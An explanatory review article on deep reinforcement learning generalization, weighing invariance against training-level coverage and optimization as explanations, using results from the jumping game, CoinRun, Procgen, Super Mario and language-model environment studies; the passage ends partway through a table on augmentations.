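# Invariance or training diversity: what explains generalization gains in reinforcement learning

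## The two explanations and the terms needed to compare them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, observes a game or other task, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. In most current work, the policy is computed by a neural network. The return is the total reward over one episode, which is one complete run of the game or task. Many researchers give later rewards less weight when they calculate the return. Training adjusts the network to increase the expected return.

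Researchers usually train an agent on a limited set of levels, where a level is one instance of a game, and the agent often fails on levels it has not seen. Many methods raise its scores on unseen levels, but why they do so is less clear. According to the invariance explanation, the agent has learned to ignore features that are irrelevant to the task. According to the coverage explanation, its training came to include more of what the test contains, which would be enough to raise its scores even if nothing else changed.

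### A jumping game with 1,271 levels

*Learning Invariances for Policy Generalization* (Tachet des Combes, Bachman and van Seijen, 2018) reports a small experiment that shows how hard it is to tell the two explanations apart. In its game, the agent controls a grey rectangle that moves along a floor and has to jump over a white one. The agent can move right or jump, and a jump clears the obstacle from only one distance, counted in pixels. Each pixel of progress earns a reward of 1. Varying the height of the floor and the position of the obstacle gives 1,271 levels, and the agent trained on six of them.

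The agent solved all six, but only 36 of the other 1,265 (2.8%). The researchers then pasted the 60-by-60-pixel game screen into a larger black screen, at one of up to 441 positions that changed from episode to episode. After training on these shifted images, the agent solved as many as 1,263 of the 1,265. Two standard learning algorithms, Double DQN and A2C, produced the same pattern.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned translation invariance. When the agent should jump depends only on its distance from the obstacle. But it can also pass the six training levels by memorizing where on the screen to jump for each obstacle position, which doesn't help on a new one. Shifting the image makes the memorized positions wrong but doesn't change the distance.

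But the shifted pictures also cover many positions, since six levels at 441 offsets make 2,646 combinations, more than twice the number of levels in the whole game. At the moment of the jump, a shifted training level and an unseen level can look the same except for where the floor line begins and ends. An agent that only learned the right response to each of several thousand pictures might score about as well as one that used the distance.

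The study's other results do not settle the question. The agent trained on shifted pictures could also jump two obstacles in a row, which it had not seen in training. That favours a rule about distance, but the researchers give no success rate, and a second obstacle at close range looks much like a first. Pooling layers, which make a network less sensitive to position, brought no improvement, but they may also discard the distance the agent needs. The researchers also trained an agent to prevent a second network from identifying which level it was playing. This worked, but the agent generalized no better than the original.

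### Levels, contexts and the generalization gap

A family of levels is formally called a contextual Markov decision process, or contextual MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a rule for the probability of each next state, and a rule for rewards. The contextual version adds a context *c*, which is drawn from a distribution *p*(*c*) at the start of each episode and stays fixed until the episode ends. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adopts a form in which the context can affect everything except the set of actions.

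In the jumping game, the context is a floor height and an obstacle position. In Procgen, a suite of 16 procedurally generated games, it is the random seed used to generate the level. The context can also be a set of physical quantities. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) uses mass, friction and latency, among others, and compares agents trained on narrower and wider ranges of them.

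Zero-shot generalization is performance on unseen levels without any further training. The usual summary of it is the generalization gap:

gap = mean return on training levels − mean return on unseen levels

An agent can have a small generalization gap and still perform poorly. Kirk and colleagues point out that an agent that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, therefore measured random play on the same levels as the trained agents, and found that scores depend heavily on how actions are chosen at test time. In the game Miner, after a fairly short training run, agents that sampled actions from the policy's probabilities averaged 5.93 on unseen levels, against 1.17 for random play. The same networks averaged 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. Two studies that choose actions differently can therefore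 report different gaps for the same agent.

### What augmentation and regularization change

Data augmentation is training on altered copies of observations, such as cropped, shifted or recoloured images. Kirk and colleagues note that one can see it either as extra data or as a way to enforce an invariance, by pushing the network towards the same output for every copy. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) explicitly uses it as extra data, altering experience from a single training context to stand in for experience from nearby ones.

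Regularization is a constraint or source of noise in training that discourages the network from fitting the peculiarities of the training set. Weight decay, for example, penalizes large weights, and dropout randomly switches off units so that the network cannot rely on particular combinations of them. Neither adds levels or images to the training set. Using a larger network does not add any either, and it also raised scores on unseen levels in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the paper that introduced Procgen.

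This seems to count against the coverage explanation, but less than it would in image classification, where the training set is fixed. A reinforcement learning agent gathers its own data, so anything that changes how it plays also changes which states it visits. A regularizer can therefore widen coverage even if nobody designed it to.

### Invariance, exact and otherwise

Let *G* be a stated set of transformations and write *gx* for the result of applying *g* to an observation *x*. A function *f* is invariant to *G* if

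*f*(*gx*) = *f*(*x*) for every *g* in *G* and every *x*.

For an agent, *f* is the policy, and the equation requires the same action probabilities before and after the change. The equation's meaning depends mostly on the choice of *G*. In the jumping game, *G* should contain shifts of the whole picture but not shifts of the obstacle alone, because moving only the obstacle changes when the agent should jump.

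A useful agent has to ignore irrelevant changes and respond to others, but it is not always obvious which changes are irrelevant. *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Machado and colleagues, 2021) includes a version of the game in which the agent has to jump over red obstacles and strike green ones. An augmentation that scrambles colours had helped in the original game, but it did harm in this version because it pushed the agent to treat red and green alike. Invariance is also easy to achieve without learning anything useful. A policy that always moves right is invariant to everything, but it crashes into the obstacles it should jump over.

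Trained networks rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so researchers measure how far the networks deviate from it. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2023) does this for image classifiers. It compares the output probabilities for *x* and *gx* over many images and transformations, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A policy with a small average error of this kind is approximately invariant.

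Average invariance depends on which observations are included. *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (2022) averages over the data distribution because requiring invariance for every possible input may be too strict. A network can then meet the requirement on familiar inputs but fail it on others. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) calls a system fully translation invariant if it gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, and partially invariant if it does so only for patterns like those in the training set. Under the coverage explanation, we would expect partial invariance.

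### Coverage, and the different ways to increase it

Coverage is how much of the variation in the test distribution the training data contains. The number of training levels is at best a rough guide to it. Agarwal and colleagues also ran the original jumping game with 286 levels, always training on 18 of them and changing only which 18. With the colour-scrambling augmentation, agents solved 71% of the test levels when the training levels were chosen at random, 51% when they were spread out so that test levels lay between them, and 34% when they were close together and most of the test levels lay outside their range. In that last arrangement, even the best method succeeded only near the training levels.

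Coverage can also grow within a level, because an agent that wanders sees more of the level's states than one that always takes the same route. Augmentation adds images of each state without adding states. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason why more levels and more images might help in the same way: both make any single level harder to recognize. Its example is a maze in which blue tiles lead to the goal and the agent sees only the squares next to its own position. If the first view identifies a training level, the agent can memorize a shortcut and ignore the tiles. It will then take that shortcut in any new maze that begins with the same view.

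*Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) separately varied the number of environments and the number of altered images per state. With ten altered images per state, going from 100 to 10,000 environments raised a robot policy's success rate under changed camera perspectives from 0.27 to 0.43. With 10,000 environments, going from 5 altered images per state to 20 raised it from 0.38 to 0.48. Evidently, neither kind of variety made the other redundant. But both changes add data, so it is unclear whether the policy became invariant to perspective or had just seen more perspectives.

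### What each explanation predicts as levels are added

Suppose a researcher trains an augmented agent and an ordinary one on 100 levels, then on 200, 400 and so on. If augmentation works through coverage, its advantage should shrink as levels are added, because the new levels bring in the variation that the altered images had supplied. The advantage should also be limited to the range of variation in those images. If a jumping agent was trained on shifts of up to 20 pixels, there would be no particular reason to expect it to handle a shift of 40.

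If augmentation works through invariance, the agent should also handle 40 pixels. Its advantage should last as long as the ordinary agent still responds to irrelevant features, which might be a long time if the network is large enough to memorize each new level.

The added levels can also teach invariance. An ordinary agent trained with the floor at every height gains nothing by tracking the height. Once it learns to ignore the height, the augmented agent loses its lead, which is also what the coverage explanation predicts. A fading advantage is therefore weaker evidence for coverage than it first appears. Scores within the range of the augmentation also do little to distinguish the two explanations. The jumping game has 41 floor heights and 31 obstacle positions, so an agent that ignores floor height faces 31 problems instead of 1,271. An agent that has seen each training level redrawn at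 all 41 heights gets much the same benefit.

The two explanations are compatible, since coverage is a property of the training data and invariance is a property of the trained policy. Training a network on many shifted copies of each input is the most common way to make it ignore shifts. Researchers still disagree about how far the learned invariance extends beyond those copies. It may not extend far. Moskalev and colleagues found classifiers that gave the right answer for every rotation of an image but used a separate set of features for each rotation.

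### Better optimization as a third explanation

A method may also raise test scores just by making training faster or more stable. Rearranging the definition of the gap gives

mean return on unseen levels = mean return on training levels − gap

so a test score can rise with no change in the gap at all. This is a live possibility for much of the literature. Kirk and colleagues list several augmentation methods that improved training scores along with test scores on Procgen or on CoinRun, a related platform game.

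Ma, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, found evidence that augmentation could help agents learn by preserving plasticity, the network's ability to keep learning from new data. Networks in reinforcement learning tend to lose plasticity, and periodically resetting part of the network restores it. Resets helped a good deal when the agent trained without augmentation but hardly at all with it, which suggests that augmentation was already preserving plasticity. Augmentation also helped when the image-processing part of the network was a frozen, pretrained model, so better visual features cannot fully explain its benefit. These experiments measured learning on the training tasks and did not test whether the benefit carries over to unseen levels.

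Training can also stall because policy updates are too large for the noisy data they are based on. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) traced some plateaus in PPO, the algorithm behind many Procgen results, to this cause. Smaller updates, or more data per update, restarted learning. A method that happened to steady the updates could therefore raise scores without improving invariance or coverage.

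The remedy is to report training scores next to test scores. In the 2018 jumping study, the ordinary agent already solved every training level, so better optimization can hardly explain the increase from 36 levels to 1,263. Higher training scores also don't always lead to higher test scores. In the Procgen game Heist, Keshari found that longer training raised the return on training levels to 6.94, well above the 3.54 of random play, but did not change the return on unseen levels.

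### Level-equivalent gain

The level-equivalent gain lets us compare a method's benefit across different numbers of training levels. It is the number of extra training levels an unmodified agent would need to match the test score of an agent that uses the method. In the invented figures below, the unmodified agent's score rises by 10 points each time its number of training levels doubles, with linear interpolation between doublings.

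| Training levels | Unmodified test score | Modified test score | Difference in score | Level-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 55 | 15 | 200 |
| 200 | 50 | 60 | 10 | 200 |
| 400 | 60 | 65 | 5 | 200 |

With 100 levels, the modified agent scores 55. The unmodified agent would need 300 levels to reach that score, so the gain is equivalent to 200 extra levels. This gain is the same in every row of the table. The difference in score still shrinks from 15 points to 5 down the table, because each extra level raises the score less when an agent already has many, so the shrinking difference doesn't mean that the method stops working as levels are added.

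A level-equivalent gain does not identify its own cause, because an agent can show one by being invariant or merely by having trained more smoothly. A more informative case would be a modified agent whose score the unmodified agent never reaches, however many levels it gets, even though both do equally well in training. More levels from the same generator could not then substitute for whatever the method changed.

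## Experiments that vary the number of levels and the size of the network

The most direct way to study coverage is to train an agent on more levels and measure how its score on unseen levels changes. Researchers at OpenAI did this in 2018 with CoinRun, a platform game they wrote for the purpose. They ran the whole experiment with each of two neural networks, so we can also use their results to calculate a level-equivalent gain from real data.

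### CoinRun with two networks

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the far left of a level and has to collect a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the episode, and the coin is the only source of reward. For each level, the generator first picks one of three difficulty settings, which affects the layout and how often obstacles appear.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on nine sets of levels. Eight held between 100 and 16,000 levels. The ninth was unbounded, and the agent that used it met about two million different levels. They trained every agent with PPO for 256 million steps, so an agent with 100 levels played each one thousands of times. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds, drew new training sets each time, and scored the final agents over 10,000 episodes.

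The smaller network, called Nature after the journal that published it, has three convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. The IMPALA network has 15 layers and connections that let signals skip some of them. The table shows the percentage of levels each agent solved.

| Training levels | Nature, training | Nature, unseen | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
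| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 99.39 | 66.58 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 99.16 | 80.25 |
| 1,000 | 95.70 | 72.51 | 97.71 | 84.84 |
| 2,000 | 92.65 | 75.60 | 97.82 | 90.92 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 97.70 | 95.87 |
| 8,000 | 88.94 | 84.02 | 98.13 | 97.29 |
| 12,000 | 89.11 | 86.41 | 98.14 | 97.51 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 98.04 | 97.77 |
| Unbounded | 90.87 | 90.04 | 98.11 | 98.29 |

Training on more levels helped both networks. The Nature agent's generalization gap narrowed from 32.7 points at 100 levels to 1.7 at 16,000. Its score on unseen levels rose by 20.8 points and its score on training levels fell by 10.2, so about a third of the narrowing came from the lower training score.

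With 100 training levels, the choice of network made no difference on unseen levels. IMPALA led by 9.7 points at 500 levels and 17.5 at 4,000, but by only 8.3 with unbounded levels. Comparing the networks at just two level counts could therefore make the lead appear to grow with the number of levels (100 and 500) or to shrink (4,000 and 16,000).

The later decline in the IMPALA agent's lead also depends on how the lead is measured. With 4,000 training levels, the Nature agent failed on 21.7% of unseen levels and the IMPALA agent on 4.1%, a ratio of about five to one. With unbounded training levels, the failure rates were 10.0% and 1.7%, a ratio of almost six to one, so by this measure the lead didn't shrink. The lead in percentage points could only shrink as the Nature agent improved, because the IMPALA agent was already solving nearly every level.

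The level-equivalent gain avoids some of this trouble. When trained on 500 levels, the IMPALA agent solved 80.25% of unseen levels. By linear interpolation, the Nature agent would need roughly 5,300 training levels to match it, so the larger network was worth about 4,800 extra levels. At 1,000 levels it was worth about 8,400. At 2,000 levels the gain has no finite value, because the IMPALA agent solved 90.92% of unseen levels, more than the Nature agent did even with unbounded training levels. The IMPALA agent's lead over the Nature agent's best result is less than one percentage point at 2,000 levels, about as large as the variation between seeds, but almost six points at 4,000 levels.

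### What the gain is made of

The two agents did not do equally well in training, which makes a score that the unmodified agent never reaches less informative. With unbounded levels, the Nature agent solved 90.87% of the levels it trained on, and IMPALA solved 98.11%. Since a test score equals the training score minus the generalization gap, IMPALA's lead on unseen levels comes partly from its higher training score and partly from its smaller gap.

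| Training levels | IMPALA's lead on unseen levels | From a higher training score | From a smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.71 | 1.31 | 8.40 |
| 1,000 | 12.33 | 2.01 | 10.32 |
| 2,000 | 15.32 | 5.17 | 10.15 |
| 4,000 | 17.52 | 7.52 | 10.00 |
| 8,000 | 13.27 | 9.19 | 4.08 |
| 16,000 | 10.19 | 8.80 | 1.39 |
| Unbounded | 8.25 | 7.24 | 1.01 |

Nearly all of the lead comes from the smaller generalization gap at 500 levels, and from better play on the training levels at 16,000. The same change of network therefore appears to improve generalization or learning, depending on how many training levels the researcher uses.

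The table is compatible with several explanations for IMPALA's smaller gap at 500 to 4,000 levels. IMPALA may ignore more of the irrelevant features, or it may interpolate better between the levels it has seen. The result at 100 levels is some evidence against a useful invariance built into the network's design, which should help most when levels are few. It seems more likely that the deeper network makes better use of the variation in its training. Coverage alone cannot explain the lead at a given number of levels, since both networks trained on equally large samples from the same generator, though the agents may have visited different states within those levels.

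### How many levels it takes to close the gap

The number of levels needed for generalization varies a lot from game to game. Cobbe and colleagues also tested CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game in which the agent must explore a larger level and collect several coins, and RandomMazes, in which the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of maze around it. Both games require memory, so they gave the IMPALA network a recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next.

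In CoinRun-Platforms, an agent trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on unseen ones. With 6,400 training levels, the scores were 11.7 and 11.4. These agents had still not converged after two billion training steps. In RandomMazes, an agent trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of them but only 87.5% of new ones, and the gap between training and test performance did not disappear until about 128,000 training mazes. In CoinRun, the IMPALA network needed only about 8,000 levels to bring the gap below one point.

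*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* extended the experiment to the 16 Procgen games, with sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, 200 million training steps and four seeds. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalization gap. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), reports that all of the games required 500 to 1,000 training levels before agents could generalize to new levels at all. The researchers recommended 500 training levels as the standard for the hard version of the games, because generalization begins to appear around that number, and 200 for the easy version.

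Much later work uses only those standard numbers of levels. This calls for caution, because in CoinRun a comparison at 500 levels would have shown little of the difference in training scores that dominates at 16,000.

Keshari audited the code behind twelve Procgen studies and found that six, including the original, report test scores as a running average over episodes played while the agent is still training. Such a score mixes several versions of the policy. This is a lesser concern, because the training scores are collected the same way and the two remain comparable.

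### Why a closed gap does not prove invariance

Training and test levels in these experiments come from the same generator, so a policy can depend on any feature that the generator treats alike in both sets without creating a gap between training and test performance. In CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the far right. An agent that runs right and avoids obstacles, without using the coin's position, would solve unseen levels as often as training levels. A zero gap is therefore not evidence that the agent has learned to seek the coin.

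The same holds for features that do vary. Suppose a generator uses 50 backgrounds and the agent has learned a slightly different rule for each. If every rule works, the agent will do as well on new levels as on old ones. It would have covered all the backgrounds without becoming invariant to them, and only a test with backgrounds missing from training would reveal this.

In some Procgen games, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* found that the gap between training and test scores was small at 500 levels only because training scores were also poor. In CoinRun, the Nature agent trained on unbounded levels had a gap of less than one point but failed on one level in ten. Unfamiliar levels don't explain these failures, because every training level was new to the agent too.

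### Why training scores can rise as levels are added

In supervised learning, where a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, a larger training set usually lowers the training score because it is harder to fit. The Nature agent's training score in CoinRun also fell as levels were added, up to 8,000 levels. In CoinRun-Platforms, the training score fell from 14.0 at 100 levels to 10.4 at 1,600, then rose to 13.8 at 102,400 and 16.0 with unbounded levels. In RandomMazes, it rose from 92.1% with 1,000 mazes to 99.2% with 16,000. In many of the Procgen games, the training score also rose past some number of levels.

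Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum, in which the agent in effect learns easy levels before hard ones even though nobody arranges them in that order. An agent that starts out acting almost at random will sometimes reach the reward on an easy level but hardly ever on a hard one. What it learns on the easy levels can then help it get far enough into the hard ones to find the reward there too.

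The training score rises as levels are added because the agent begins to generalize within its own training set. With 100 levels, it can memorize a route through each easy one, but a memorized route is useless on a hard level. With thousands of levels, memorizing takes longer than learning to jump over a gap, and that skill carries over to hard levels. The rise can't just be due to the availability of easy levels, since a random sample of 100 levels contains, on average, the same share of easy ones as a sample of 100,000.

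In a supporting experiment, the Procgen researchers trained an agent on only a single hard level in each of eight games. After 200 million steps, the average return was 0 in all eight. The same algorithm makes progress in these games when it trains on the full range of levels, which suggests that variety helps the agent find rewards in the first place. The experiment isn't a clean test of the curriculum, because the researchers chose levels that were difficult to explore. A cleaner test would hold the number of levels fixed and remove the easy ones.

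Experiments on language models come closer to such a test. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained models on problems from programs that can generate unlimited examples and adjust their difficulty. For instance, a program can make a sorting problem harder by lengthening the list of numbers. In one condition, the difficulty rose whenever the model solved at least 90% of the hardest current problems. In others, it stayed within a fixed range. When that range included only easy problems, the model mastered them and stopped learning, and when it was very wide, few problems were at a level the model could learn from.

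The researchers then trained four models on 256 types of problem at once. The adaptive runs reached difficulties between 0 and 12, depending on the problem type. The fixed runs drew from difficulties 0 to 20 throughout, which included every difficulty the adaptive runs used. All four models still did better with adaptive training, so the advantage must have come from training on problems at a suitable time rather than from wider coverage.

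This curriculum was deliberate, and the implicit one in CoinRun-Platforms may not work the same way. But the result does show that the mix of difficulties can raise scores by improving learning, apart from any increase in coverage. Adding levels to a game may both improve learning and increase coverage, so a curve of test scores against the number of levels is not a pure measure of coverage. The split of IMPALA's lead in CoinRun is also less clear, because some of the lead that comes from a higher training score may reflect better generalization between training levels.

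### A fixed sequence of levels

Many older benchmarks, including the Atari games, put the agent through the same game in the same order every time. To find out what agents learn this way, the Procgen researchers trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels. Each episode began with the first level, moved to the next when the agent completed one, and ended as soon as the agent failed. The sequence had no end, but agents rarely got beyond the 20th level in any game.

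In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels, and their rising training scores looked like ordinary progress. The researchers then presented levels in random order, and *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* concludes that the agents had "learned almost nothing about the underlying level distribution".

Long training therefore cannot make up for a lack of levels. But the result doesn't favour either explanation of generalization, because both predict failure here. Twenty levels cover very little of what the generator can produce, and replaying the same few levels doesn't teach an agent to ignore their peculiarities. The sequence also gives the agent far more practice on the first level than on the 20th, so the effective number of training levels was probably below 20.

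### Wider networks

IMPALA and Nature differ in design as well as size, so the Procgen researchers tested size more cleanly by keeping the IMPALA design and multiplying the number of channels in every convolutional layer by 1, 2 or 4. A channel is one pattern detector, and doubling the channels roughly quadruples the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. They trained each version on 500 levels per game and on the full range of levels.

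Wider networks scored higher both with 500 training levels and with the full range of levels. The Nature network, which had been usable in CoinRun, almost completely failed to train. An agent that meets new levels throughout training cannot overfit to a small set, so wider networks must also learn faster or represent better policies. Some of their gain at 500 levels presumably has the same source. There are no results for the three widths at other numbers of levels, so we can't calculate how many extra training levels would give the same gain as a wider network.

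Cobbe and colleagues also tried a larger version of IMPALA on CoinRun, with five residual blocks instead of three and twice as many channels. It did better than the standard version both with 500 levels and with an unbounded set of levels. They saw diminishing returns from networks larger than this.

Implicit regularization is one proposed explanation for why a larger network might overfit less, despite having more room to memorize. The idea is that training itself steers a large network towards solutions that generalize, without any penalty or added noise. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studied agents that link reward to irrelevant features of what they observe, while the rules of the task stay the same. It found signs of implicit regularization in artificial tasks built for the purpose, then tested the idea in CoinRun.

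In some supervised problems, test error falls as a network grows, rises when the network is just large enough to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent. Veselý, Todorov and Sabatelli (2025), in *On The Presence of Double-Descent in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report preliminary evidence of a similar curve over the course of training in agents with large networks. The second fall coincided with a lasting drop in the randomness of the policy, which they take as a sign that excess capacity acts as a regularizer. However, this correlation doesn't show whether the agents had become invariant to anything.

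### Average pooling

Some recent studies of Procgen have found that the arrangement of the network matters more than its size. The IMPALA network's convolutional layers output feature maps, each a grid that records where in the image one pattern occurs. The standard version joins all the grids into one list and passes it to a fully connected layer. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) first replaces each grid with its average, a step called global average pooling, which keeps how strongly the pattern is present but discards where it occurs.

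Pooling also shrinks the network. At twice the standard width, IMPALA has 1.44 million parameters, 73% of them in the layer that follows the flattened feature maps, while the pooled version has about 409,000. Across all 16 games, with five runs each, the largest pooled network scored 17% higher on unseen levels than the largest IMPALA network, with 35% fewer parameters.

With 200 training levels in the easy version of the games, the two networks did almost equally well on the training levels, and most of the difference appeared on unseen ones. The pooled network did better on both training and unseen levels in the hard version, and it also did better when agents trained on the full range of levels. As with IMPALA and Nature, the gain seems to come from both better learning and a smaller gap between performance on training and unseen levels, in proportions that depend on the setting.

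This study also measured a specific invariance, which most studies of network size do not. In the game BigFish, the researchers shifted all the fish by up to eight pixels, left the background in place, and recorded how much the action probabilities changed. The probabilities changed a good deal in the standard network and much less in the pooled one. Across Procgen, pooling helped most in games where the agent moves around the screen. In games where the view follows the agent, position on the screen is a more reliable guide, and the standard network sometimes did better early in training.

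That pattern fits the invariance explanation well, but pooling both makes the network less sensitive to position and removes most of its parameters. The researchers also tried an intermediate design that averages each map down to a two-by-two grid. It has a parameter count between those of the other two networks, and its scores also fell between theirs in games where the agent moves around the screen, so the result doesn't show which change matters. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the reduction in parameters matters. In its experiments, pooling let networks grow wider and deeper where the standard design got worse, and the paper attributes this mainly to a small, well-structured connection between the image-processing layers and the rest of the network.

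In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) found that IMPALA also improved when they shrank its large connecting layer without pooling. This adds some evidence for the parameter account. It also means that reducing translation sensitivity can't be the only way to get a gain, though it may still add to the gain from pooling.

Pooling helped in Procgen, but Tachet des Combes and colleagues found no benefit from pooling layers in the 2018 jumping game. This may be because each cell in IMPALA's final maps can draw on the whole screen, so the network can detect "obstacle just ahead" as a single pattern before averaging discards the pattern's location. In a shallower network, averaging may also discard the distance to the obstacle.

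### Sharper images

The main subject of the 2026 study was the resolution of the image. Procgen shows agents a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, and the researchers rebuilt the games so that they could vary this from 48 to 112 without changing the levels or the field of view. They tested three network widths, with and without pooling. Scores are on a scale where 1 is optimal play and 0 is about what an agent achieves without seeing the screen. (Keshari found that purely random actions score below this zero in most of the games.)

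The best pooled network scored 0.674 on unseen levels, compared with 0.527 for the best standard network. Both had the greatest width, but the pooled network used 112 pixels and the standard network used 80. With 200 training levels, most agents already scored about 0.9 in training. For the widest pooled network, going from 48 to 112 pixels narrowed the gap between training and unseen levels from about 0.30 to 0.23, mainly by raising scores on unseen levels.

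The gain from resolution shrank but persisted when agents trained on the full range of levels. Trumpp and colleagues conclude that it reflects better perception and is not merely an artifact of limited training variety. This seems right, though it raises a possibility that neither invariance nor training diversity covers. The sharper image supplies information that the coarse image had lost, such as which way a small fish is facing, without adding levels or pushing the agent to ignore anything. The largest improvements came in Dodgeball and StarPilot, where the agent has to track small moving objects.

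### Recent studies that count levels or environments

In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) repeated the CoinRun design on a larger game, Super Mario Bros. They trained PPO agents on 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 50,000 generated levels and tested them on 1,000 others. They used three reward schemes. The runner earned reward only for progress and for finishing, while the killer also earned it for defeating enemies and the collector for picking up items. The table gives the percentage of unseen levels won.

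| Agent | 100 levels | 1,000 levels | 10,000 levels | 50,000 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 9.1 | 46.2 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| Killer | 22.2 | 54.0 | 82.3 | 68.0 |
| Collector | 20.2 | 53.5 | 75.1 | 85.5 |

These percentages overstate how reliably the agents won, because a level counted as won if the agent reached the goal in any of ten attempts. If all levels were equally hard, a 10% chance of success per attempt would give a win rate of 65%. The comparison between columns is still fair, and it shows that the number of levels had a large effect. Each tenfold increase multiplied the odds of winning by 3.7 for the runner, 2.8 for the killer and 4.3 for the collector.

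The killer did worse with 50,000 training levels than with 10,000. Arimura and colleagues suggest that this is because all agents trained for the same number of steps, so each level came up less often in the larger set. Fighting enemies may also take more practice than running. If so, the drop is a failure of learning and would show up on the training levels too, but this is hard to tell because the researchers don't report scores for those levels. They also didn't measure how different the levels were from one another. A set of 50,000 may contain many near-duplicates and so have only slightly better coverage than a set of 10,000.

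Work on language models usually counts environments instead of levels. An environment here is a type of task, or a set of tools and data for an agent, and it can supply many problems. Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, where each larger set included the smaller ones, and tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 other environments. Every model did better as the number of training environments grew.

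Each of these environments can generate unlimited problems, so the models trained on only one had plenty of data but little variety in the types of task. For example, a model trained only to sort lists gets no practice at Sudoku, however many lists it sorts. This fits the coverage explanation if we measure coverage by types of task. It could also fit a form of invariance, if practice on many tasks teaches a model ways of reasoning that don't depend on the task. We can't distinguish between these explanations using the accuracy figures alone.

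Two studies of agents that use software tools report similar curves. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of training environments from 0 to 1,978 and measured performance in four areas. The average score rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with marked jumps between 10 and 500 environments and smaller gains after that. The web search score rose from 7.0% to 47.0%, which accounts for half of the rise in the average. The model at zero environments had none of this training, so the total gain includes the benefit of any practice with tools as well as the benefit of variety.

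*EnvFactory* (2026) compares 50, 75 and 85 environments and also reports diminishing returns, because going from 50 to 75 helped more than going from 75 to 85. It suggests the later environments may overlap with earlier ones. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so we would expect a smaller gain from the second even if every environment were equally useful.

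## Augmentation and regularization tested at different numbers of levels

If augmentation and regularization only make up for having too few training levels, their advantage should fade once an agent has enough of them. Most studies can't test this because they use a single number of training levels. A few used two or more, and their results are mixed.

### Regularization on 500 CoinRun levels

Cobbe and colleagues tried several ways of reducing overfitting in CoinRun, always with 500 training levels. With that many levels, the unmodified IMPALA agent solved only 80% of unseen levels, which left plenty of room for improvement.

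L2 regularization, a form of weight decay, noticeably narrowed the generalization gap. Dropout narrowed it less, even though the dropout agents trained for twice as long. A version of cutout, an augmentation that covers random rectangles of the image with random colours, also raised scores on unseen levels. So did batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network using the average and spread of the current batch.

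The largest gains came from adding randomness to the agent's behaviour. One experiment sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one, and another increased PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for spreading its probability over several actions. Each change helped more than L2, dropout, cutout or batch normalization, although these agents also had twice the usual training time. The gains fit the coverage explanation, because random moves bring the agent into more of a level's states. But random moves also make a memorized sequence of moves unreliable, which encourages the agent to respond to what is on the screen.

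When Cobbe and colleagues combined cutout, batch normalization and L2 regularization, the agent did only slightly better than with one of them alone. They suggest that the methods "are perhaps addressing similar underlying causes of poor generalization". If so, a shortage of images is unlikely to be the shared cause, because L2 adds no images.

However, methods that work for different reasons can still overlap. If cutout and L2 each let the agent solve the same extra levels, adding the second to the first would help little. The combination may also have been too strong, since a penalty that works well alone can be excessive alongside two other regularizers. And because these experiments used only one number of levels, they cannot show whether any of the gains shrink as the number of levels grows.

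### Eight augmentations on 100 and 200 levels

Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, varied the number of levels. Their method, RAD, alters the images that PPO trains on and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. They tested eight augmentations in the easy versions of three Procgen games, with 20 million training steps and three runs per condition. The table lists the mean return on unseen levels for plain PPO and four of the augmentations.

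| Game | Training levels | PPO | Crop | Cutout | Coloured cutout | Colour jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 100 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| BigFish | 200 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
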